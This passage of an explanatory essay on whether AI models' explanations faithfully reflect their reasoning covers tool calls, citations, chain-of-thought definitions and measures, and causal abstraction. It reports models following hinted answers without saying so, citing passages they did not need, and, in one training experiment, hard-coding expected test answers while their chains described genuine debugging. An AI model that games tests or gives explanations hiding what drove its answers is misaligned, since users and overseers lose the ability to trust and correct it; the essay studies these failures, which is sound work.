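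In this case, the answer did not follow from the result. The code would count as a faithful explanation only if someone assumed that the model had used the code's output. A test could check this by holding the suggestion fixed and changing the output. If the model gave the suggested option whatever the code returned, the code would fail the causal-use test. A careful user could also notice the problem without an experiment, because the record still contained the correct result, which contradicted the answer.

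On one occasion, GPT-4o instead wrote incorrect code that produced the suggested answer. The question concerned three red and three blue lava lamps in a random row, with three random lamps switched on. It asked for the probability that the leftmost lamp is red and the leftmost lamp that is on is also red. The first lamp is red half the time. If it is, there is a 1/2 chance that it is also the leftmost lamp that is on, and otherwise there is a 2/5 chance that the leftmost lamp that is on is red, since two of the other five are red. The correct answer is therefore

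1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/5) = 7/20

GPT-4o's code returned 0.5, which matched the suggested answer of 1/2. The forum post attributes the error to treating the two events as independent. That mistake alone would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the code must have contained another.

Here the answer depended on the code and matched its output, so the code passes the causal-use test. If the suggestion led GPT-4o to write the code that way, nothing in the record shows it, and the user sees only a mathematical mistake. We can't tell from one case whether the suggestion was responsible, because GPT-4o also got about 4% of the questions wrong in Python without a suggestion. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask the question many times with and without the suggestion and compare the programs.

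### Results that a model ignores or already expects

Models sometimes ignore tool results even when nobody has suggested an answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each tool returned a value that differed from the one a model would probably remember. If the answer contained the returned value, the model had evidently used the tool.

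Most of the models usually used the result once they made the call. Two Qwen models ignored it in 0.67% of tasks, and 17 of the 19 models did so in less than 6%. The exceptions were two older models, Llama-3.1-70B at 11.17% and Llama-3.1-8B at 30.43%. Llama-3.1-8B also failed to make a valid call in about 21% of tasks, so it ignored roughly 38% of the results it received. No model used the tools properly in more than 86.33% of tasks, mainly because even the best ones often skipped a call they needed.

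Tool calls whose results settle the answer are good tests of causal use, because the experimenter can change the result and check the answer for the one value that should follow from it. A result that the model ignores clearly fails this test, but it can still mislead a user who sees that the model consulted a financial database and assumes that the figure in the answer came from there.

A tool result that matches an answer the model has already reached is harder to classify. Suppose a model works out in its reasoning that 17 × 23 = 391, sends the multiplication to a calculator, receives 391 and answers 391. If an experimenter deletes the call, the answer stays the same. If the experimenter changes the result to 401, the model might answer 401, or it might recalculate and keep 391. The call can therefore fail a causal-use test that deletes it but pass one that replaces its result. The call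 may have been a check that would have caught an error, but a user who sees only the call will wrongly conclude that the calculator supplied the answer.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this confirmatory tool usage. They tested open-weight models with search, web browsing and Python on five sets of problems. On all but the simplest set, most models wrote their longest passage of reasoning in the first step. Su and colleagues attribute this largely to models solving problems internally and then using tools to verify the solution. But they mainly studied the resources the extra text used, and the length of the first step doesn't show how often the later calls only confirmed an answer. A model may also need a long first step to plan its calls.

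A tool can also settle an answer that the user expects the model to justify another way. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models competition mathematics problems for which code was useful but not enough for a full solution. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% when the models had access to a code interpreter. But solutions with correct final answers left out slightly more of the reference solutions' steps, an average of 48.8% with the interpreter and 46.2% without it.

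The difference is small, and a solution can leave out a reference step because it takes another valid route. Clearer evidence comes from solutions that the researchers' measures had marked as high-risk. The researchers read these and found that about 55% relied on tools in place of necessary reasoning. In one example, a model searched numerically for the smallest value of an expression and treated the best one it found as the minimum, without proving that no smaller value existed. The tool calls determined the answer, so they would pass the causal-use test. The solution may be a faithful account of a weak argument if it openly describes the search, but it is misleading if the model presents the result as proved.

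### Citations added after the answer

Search results have a further use, because models often cite the documents they retrieved. A reader will normally take a citation to mean that the cited passage supports the sentence and that the model got the information from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat these as separate conditions. They call a citation faithful if

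- the document is among those the model retrieved,
- it supports the statement, and
- it had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory, look for a passage that agrees, and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation mark usually comes after the statement, so editing the mark cannot change the statement. The passage might have influenced the statement, but removing it will show no effect if the model would have written the same thing without it.

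Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model built for answering from documents. They copied short phrases from its answers into other documents and ran the model again. It cited the altered document in 57% of cases when that document was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random document.

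Some of those citations might have appeared without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control:

effect of the phrase = P(citation | phrase added) − P(citation | phrase not added)

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

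For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control was zero, because removing the phrase restored the original documents and therefore the original citations. The phrase moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

The control made a large difference for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted any citation of the altered document, the rate was 79% to 90% with the phrase, which would look alarming without the control, and 100% without the phrase. It was 100% because they had selected documents that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the copied statement, the phrase had an effect of about 11 to 20 percentage points, but only one set of questions was large enough to estimate it reliably.

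Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points. But the agents had to use a fixed set of passages, so the result may not hold when they do their own searches.

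These experiments show that a model can choose a citation by matching words rather than by where the information came from, but they don't directly show that the answers came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They did not examine individual cases to see how often this explanation applied. Removing the article about Ledger would test more directly whether the model needed it.

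A citation can also meet all three conditions and still mislead. Suppose a user mentions that a herbal supplement seems to help them sleep and asks whether it works. The model searches for the supplement's benefits, bases its answer on a favourable article and cites it. The article supports the answer and caused it. But the user's remark influenced the search query, and a neutral query might have found studies in which the supplement had no effect.

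### What a user can see in the record

Tool records have an advantage over chains of thought because software other than the model writes the results. If a system displays its log unaltered, the user can trust that the interpreter returned 101 or that the search found a certain article. This makes some failures easy to spot, but not all, and passing the causal-use test does not determine which ones.

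| Case | Causal-use test | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored result | Fails | The result contradicts the answer |
| Call that confirms a settled answer | Can pass or fail, depending on the edit | The earlier answer, if the record includes the reasoning |
| Citation of a passage the model did not need | Fails | Nothing unusual, if the passage supports the statement |
| Program that only returns a value | Passes | The missing calculation, to someone who reads code |
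| Search query that favours one answer | Passes | The query, but not the reason for it |
| Program written to reach a favoured answer | Passes | An error, if the user can check the program against the question |

The last case matters less for questions with a definite answer. Anyone who can program can check the pens program against the question and see that it is right, whereas the lava-lamp program would fail this check. Once we know the pens program is right, it makes little difference why the model wrote it.

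Many decisions have no single correct program. Suppose a model deciding whether to interview a job applicant writes a program that gives 2 points for each year of experience and 3 for a degree, with an interview for anyone who reaches 12. An applicant with four years of experience and a degree gets 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 points and no interview. For the same résumé under a different name, the model would have set the threshold at 10. The interpreter ran the program as written, changing the threshold would change the decision, and 12 is not obviously unreasonable. The rejected applicant would conclude that one more year of experience would have been enough. But the model writes a new program for each application, and this one doesn't show that the threshold depended on the name.

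## What would have to be added to causal use

A defender of the causal-use criterion can accept that the job applicant's program leaves out the name and still call it faithful. The interpreter ran exactly that program, and it refused the interview because 11 is less than 12. A full defence of the criterion along these lines needs three premises:

1. An explanation of an output need only report the last step before it.
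2. Every explanation is selective, so leaving something out does not make it unfaithful.
3. What produced the rationale is a separate question, which needs its own explanation.

If all three hold, causal use is enough whenever the last step receives only the rationale. Each is partly true, but how strongly they support the criterion depends on what people use explanations for.

### Where an explanation can stop

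Every cause has earlier causes. The program's threshold depended on the applicant's name, the effect of the name depended on the model's training, and the training depended on text that people wrote years before. An explanation has to stop somewhere, and the last step looks like a natural place because everything earlier affects the output only through it. Barez and colleagues describe a related view that when a model solves a hard problem, its chain of thought is the computation itself, written out where people can read it.

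*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a common philosophical account in which a causal explanation identifies what made a difference to an outcome, answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and gives some means of controlling the outcome. By this standard, "income too low" correctly explains what would have happened if the second stage of the loan model had received a different sentence. But an applicant can change their income or address, not the sentence, and "income too low" misleads them about the effect of changing either.

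Readers usually want to know how changes to the input would affect the output. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assesses patients for heart disease and cites a patient's age. An observer will infer that the verdict might change for a patient of a different age. If a hiring model's explanation states that it ignores gender and race, Mayne and colleagues expect an observer to predict the same decision for an otherwise identical candidate of another gender or race. So an explanation has to connect the decision to the input, but it doesn't have to cover how the model was trained. A reader can find out whether a higher income would have changed a model's decision without knowing its training history.

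Some readers need to understand only the last step. A radiologist who is about to correct a concept score wants to know how the classifier will respond to the new number, and an engineer may be looking for a bug in the second stage alone. Causal use is a much better criterion for these readers than for the applicant.

No one disputes that explanations are selective. As the Stanford AI Lab points out, an engineer can walk through every operation in a neural network and still not learn whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Barez and colleagues likewise ask only that a chain of thought work as an idealised causal model, which leaves out most of the computation. But some factors can't be left out. A physicist who works out how long a pendulum takes to swing can usually ignore air resistance but not the length of the string. Similarly, when an applicant's postcode is listed,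 the explanation can't omit it.

A defender may object that this standard is higher than the one we apply to people, who also rationalise. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for keeping it. In critical fields, we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas developers often use chains of thought without any such check. Training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its written reasoning. And we are allowed to inspect a model's internal states, but not a person's. The third reason is weaker because they also say that detailed inspection methods scale poorly to large models. The first is the most persuasive, and it is an argument for checking any explanation, whether it comes from a person or a model.

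The premise that a rationale's origin is a separate question works well in a courtroom, where a jury may convict because of what a witness said and lawyers can separately ask why the witness said it. It also works for a calculator's result, which other software produced and anyone can check. It works badly when one model writes both the rationale and the answer and the reader is asking about that model. The defender can keep the premise by claiming faithfulness only to the last stage, but that doesn't answer the loan applicant's question, which was about the lender.

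### Two stricter definitions

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to meet four conditions:

- causal relevance, meaning that each step matters, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer
- causal dependence, meaning that the answer comes from the reasoning and not from some ulterior factor
- completeness, meaning that the chain discloses every critical cause of the answer
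- soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law

One of their examples asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. Someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, and the model copies it into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning its source. The copied step may well determine the answer, so this chain could pass a causal-use test even though it is incomplete.

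Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The second position is better, since an accurate report of a bad argument is still accurate. They also describe a weaker kind of chain, whose steps affect the answer but may leave out other important causes, and they call it partially transparent. That seems fair for a chain with a few gaps, but too generous for the loan sentence, which would mislead any applicant who acted on it.

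*Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines faithfulness by three conditions on the prompt *P*, the chain *C* and the answer *A*:

sufficiency: H(*A* | *C*) is low

completeness: I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

necessity: *A* depends causally on *C*

Necessity is causal use, so the definition adds two conditions to it, sufficiency and completeness. A chain is sufficient if knowing it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if, once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.

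The conditions can come apart, as four versions of the loan model show. In each version the first stage looks only at the postcode.

| What the second stage does | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the sentence and checks the postcode list itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses if the sentence is "income too low" or the applicant is self-employed | No | No | Yes |
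| Ignores everything and decides at random | No | Yes | No |

When the second stage checks the list itself, the sentence always matches the decision, but editing the sentence doesn't change the decision. When self-employment also counts, editing the sentence changes the decision for employed applicants, but the sentence alone doesn't determine the decision. If the decision is random, the sentence is trivially complete, because nothing in the application could have helped predict the outcome.

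The study calls the conditions logically independent, and this is nearly right. The exception is that a perfectly sufficient chain must be complete, because

I(*P*; *A* | *C*) = H(*A* | *C*) − H(*A* | *P*, *C*) ≤ H(*A* | *C*)

If the chain leaves no uncertainty about the answer, there is none left for the prompt to remove.

The original loan model, in the top row, meets all three conditions even though its sentence never mentions the postcode. The two definitions evidently use "completeness" differently. Barez and colleagues require the chain to disclose the causes of the answer, while the information-flow version requires only that nothing bypass the chain. The loan model meets the second requirement because the postcode's influence passes through the sentence. Disclosure is the only condition in either definition that clearly excludes this sentence.

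The information-flow conditions also treat the chain as a single block, so they do not require the model to use its steps in the way the chain presents them. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, add a requirement of this kind. They work out which earlier steps are enough to justify each new step, then divide the model's dependence on its earlier reasoning into two parts:

*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

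*D*₂ is the information that steps take from their stated support, and *D*₁ is the extra information they take from elsewhere in the chain. The unfaithful share is *D*₁ / *D*. In the pens problem, the answer 101 needs only "12 × 8 = 96" and the 5 loose pens. If an earlier guess of "about 100" also made 101 more likely, that influence would count towards *D*₁. A higher unfaithful share at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but not consistently with whether the answer was correct. Because the measure always takes the question as given, it would not detect a hint in the question that shaped every step.

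### Measures that disagree about dependence

To estimate sufficiency, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives the chain to a separate model and measures how uncertain that model is about the answer. It has two ways to estimate necessity. One compares the probabilities of possible answers when the model can read the whole text with those when the answer tokens cannot read the chain:

masking measure = D_KL(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

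D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The other measure uses gradients. For each token *t*, let *g*ₜ be how strongly a tiny change in the token's internal representation would affect the model's error on the answer. Then

gradient measure = sum of *g*ₜ over the chain / sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt, chain and answer

The study tested these measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether each chain explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. The gradient and sufficiency measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher. The masking measure ranked DeepSeek higher, because hiding the chain changed its answers more than Qwen3-8B's, and the difference was statistically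 significant.

The study concludes that the masking measure is biased. The measure may instead have captured dependence correctly, and dependence may not track acknowledgement, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found with a different method. A hint that gives the answer stays in the prompt when the chain is hidden, so a model that acknowledges the hint can still give the same answer without the chain. The gradient measure's success is also weak evidence, because any measure that separates two models has an even chance of ranking them as expected.

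Zaman and Srivastava used more cases in their benchmark of faithfulness measures, which uses pairs of models with different false beliefs. A measure's score is the share of cases in which it rates the explanation that is faithful to the model higher, so guessing would give 0.5. They tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. No measure beat guessing in all eight combinations of model and task. Rewording the chain did best, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five combinations, but it never exceeded 0.61. On multi-step reasoning, no measure did significantly better than guessing.

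On checking facts, replacing the chain with dots scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma, so the same deletion test usually picked the right explanation for one model and the wrong one for the other. This makes some sense if the test measures only whether text affects the answer, because an explanation can do that whether or not it matches the model's beliefs. Some of the benchmark's scores are unreliable, though, because the method depends on the models adopting the false beliefs, and a check suggested that they often had not done so for the analogies.

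### Training the answer to depend on the chain

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also tries to make models rely on their chains, by changing how reinforcement learning updates them. It leaves the rewards alone and tests four methods:

- The update mask stops the answer tokens from reading the prompt while the training program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask lets them read it, but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen this direct route.
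- CoT Gradient allows only the tokens in the chain to contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it becomes less dependable.

All four operate only during training. When someone later uses the model, it can read the prompt as before.

In the first experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from questions that included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its chains seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear much more often. The researchers then changed the number in either the prompt or the chain to see which affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With either mask or CoT Gradient, the chain usually had at least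 as much effect as the prompt.

The second experiment rewarded models for repairing faulty programs to pass visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected answers, so they passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models described genuine debugging in their chains and almost never mentioned the table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, they mentioned the table there far more often, but they still cheated. Results were similar for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

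The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to hints that were absent from training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary mathematics problems then received wrong hints. It followed them about as often with CoT Gradient as without it. Under ordinary training, its chains became less and less likely to reveal the hint. With CoT Gradient, the share of hint-following chains that revealed the hint at least implicitly rose to about 90%, while the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady.

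These results are useful because a person who reads the chain can now catch some of the cheating. They do not show that closing the direct path makes a chain reveal everything that shaped it. In the programming task, chains trained with the gradient mask still did not reveal the table. This is not a clear counterexample, though, because that method had also failed to reduce direct dependence on the prompt.

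The kind of information the chains disclosed is a better reason for doubt. If the answer cannot draw on the prompt directly, it needs a guessed number or a table of answers to appear in the chain. But the chain can leave out that the number came from a professor. It can also leave out a candidate's name, which can affect an interview decision by making the model more likely to write "too senior".

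### Predicting the model on new inputs

Mayne and colleagues drop the requirement of causal use. They ask if an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, whether or not the model needed the explanation to reach its answer. They expect models to do more and more of their reasoning in a single forward pass, which would leave fewer explanations with any causal role.

A version of the loan case shows that an explanation can be accurate without the model using it. Suppose an auditor who knows the first stage's rule writes a note after each decision, and the model never receives the note. For the refused applicant, the note reads "postcode on the list".

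| | "Income too low", read by the second stage | "Postcode on the list", written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Does editing it change the decision? | Yes | No |
| What a reader expects if income rises to 90,000 | Probably approval (wrong) | Refusal (right) |
| What a reader expects if the postcode changes to one off the list | Refusal (wrong) | Approval (right) |

The note fails the causal-use criterion completely and is the better explanation of the two.

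To test explanations from real models, Mayne and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer, in random order.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question.
3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's real answer to the similar question.

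They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves, called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. The tests used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually described real cases that differed in at most two features. Five predictors tried to predict 18 models, and explanations from every model helped, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

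A plausible explanation might help even if it had nothing to do with the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, the gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information specific to the model. But borrowed explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the measured benefit did not depend on special access to the model's reasoning.

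The test can reveal a factor that influenced a model's choice but was missing from its explanation. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though its explanation had not mentioned gender. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading and warn that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is at stake.

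Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark also included a prediction measure, which scored below 0.08 in every combination, but we can't judge the method of Mayne and colleagues by these scores. The benchmark's version measures whether an explanation helps to predict the answer to the same question, and in most of the tasks both explanations in a pair support the same answer. Its results are also yes-or-no, so the two explanations often tie, which counts as a failure. The test with dots rose from 0.01 to 0.82 on Qwen's fact-checking task only because Zaman and Srivastava replaced its yes-or-no result with a continuous score.

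A more serious limitation is that the results depend on which similar questions the researchers choose. Suppose a model rejects applicants because they have a listed postcode, but its explanation is "income too low". If nearly all of those applicants also have low incomes, someone who reads the explanation will predict most real decisions correctly, and the explanation will score well. The error shows up only when income and postcode vary separately. Mayne and colleagues use real cases because artificial ones can be incoherent, such as a patient with a medically impossible history. But real cases also preserve correlations like the one between income and postcode, which can hide the error.

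An explanation can predict every answer correctly and still describe the wrong process. Barez and colleagues cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route in the network estimated the sum from numbers close to these, while other features did the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, a method that always gives the right sum.

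### Causal abstraction

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it really carries the one when it adds. The theory of causal abstraction describes when a simple account of a process is true of a more complicated system. Barez and colleagues build this theory into their definition of faithfulness, so the simple account must match the system's behaviour both normally and when someone changes an intermediate value.

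The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third.

1. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the stored result should be 4 and the output 9.
2. For 4, 5 and 6, the stored result should be 9 and the output 15.
3. If someone puts the stored 9 into the first calculation, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

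The researchers choose the part of the network they think holds the stored result, copy its state from the second calculation into the first, and check whether the network outputs 14. The share of swaps that produce the predicted result is called interchange intervention accuracy. If a network adds perfectly but scores badly, it adds by some other method.

The same test would work for carrying in addition. The sum 36 + 59 carries a one, but 31 + 52 does not. If a network stores the carried digit somewhere, copying that state from the second sum into the first should change the output from 95 to 85. This goes further than editing a chain of thought because it checks whether something inside the network plays the role the explanation describes. It would also show that the loan sentence is unfaithful, provided the account under test began with the application. Under that account, raising the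 income should change the sentence, but in the loan model it does not.

The main objection is to how the account's parts are matched to the network's. Information in a network is usually spread over many numbers, so researchers use a mathematical function, called an alignment map, to locate each intermediate value. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this function can be as complicated as you like, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also tested untrained language models, with random weights, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models could not do the task, yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, because a powerful enough function can supply structure that the network lacks.

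Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear functions, but that assumes networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that looser matching may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they think studying generalisation and prediction is the best way to explore the problem. A sensible precaution is to also fit the same kind of function to an untrained network. If the untrained network matches the explanation just as closely, the trained network's match is no evidence that it works as the explanation describes.

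For a rejected loan applicant, changing details of the application is enough to expose the misleading sentence. Looking inside the model matters more to someone deciding whether to trust it on inputs unlike any that people have tried, because an explanation that has predicted well so far may fail on them if it describes the wrong process.
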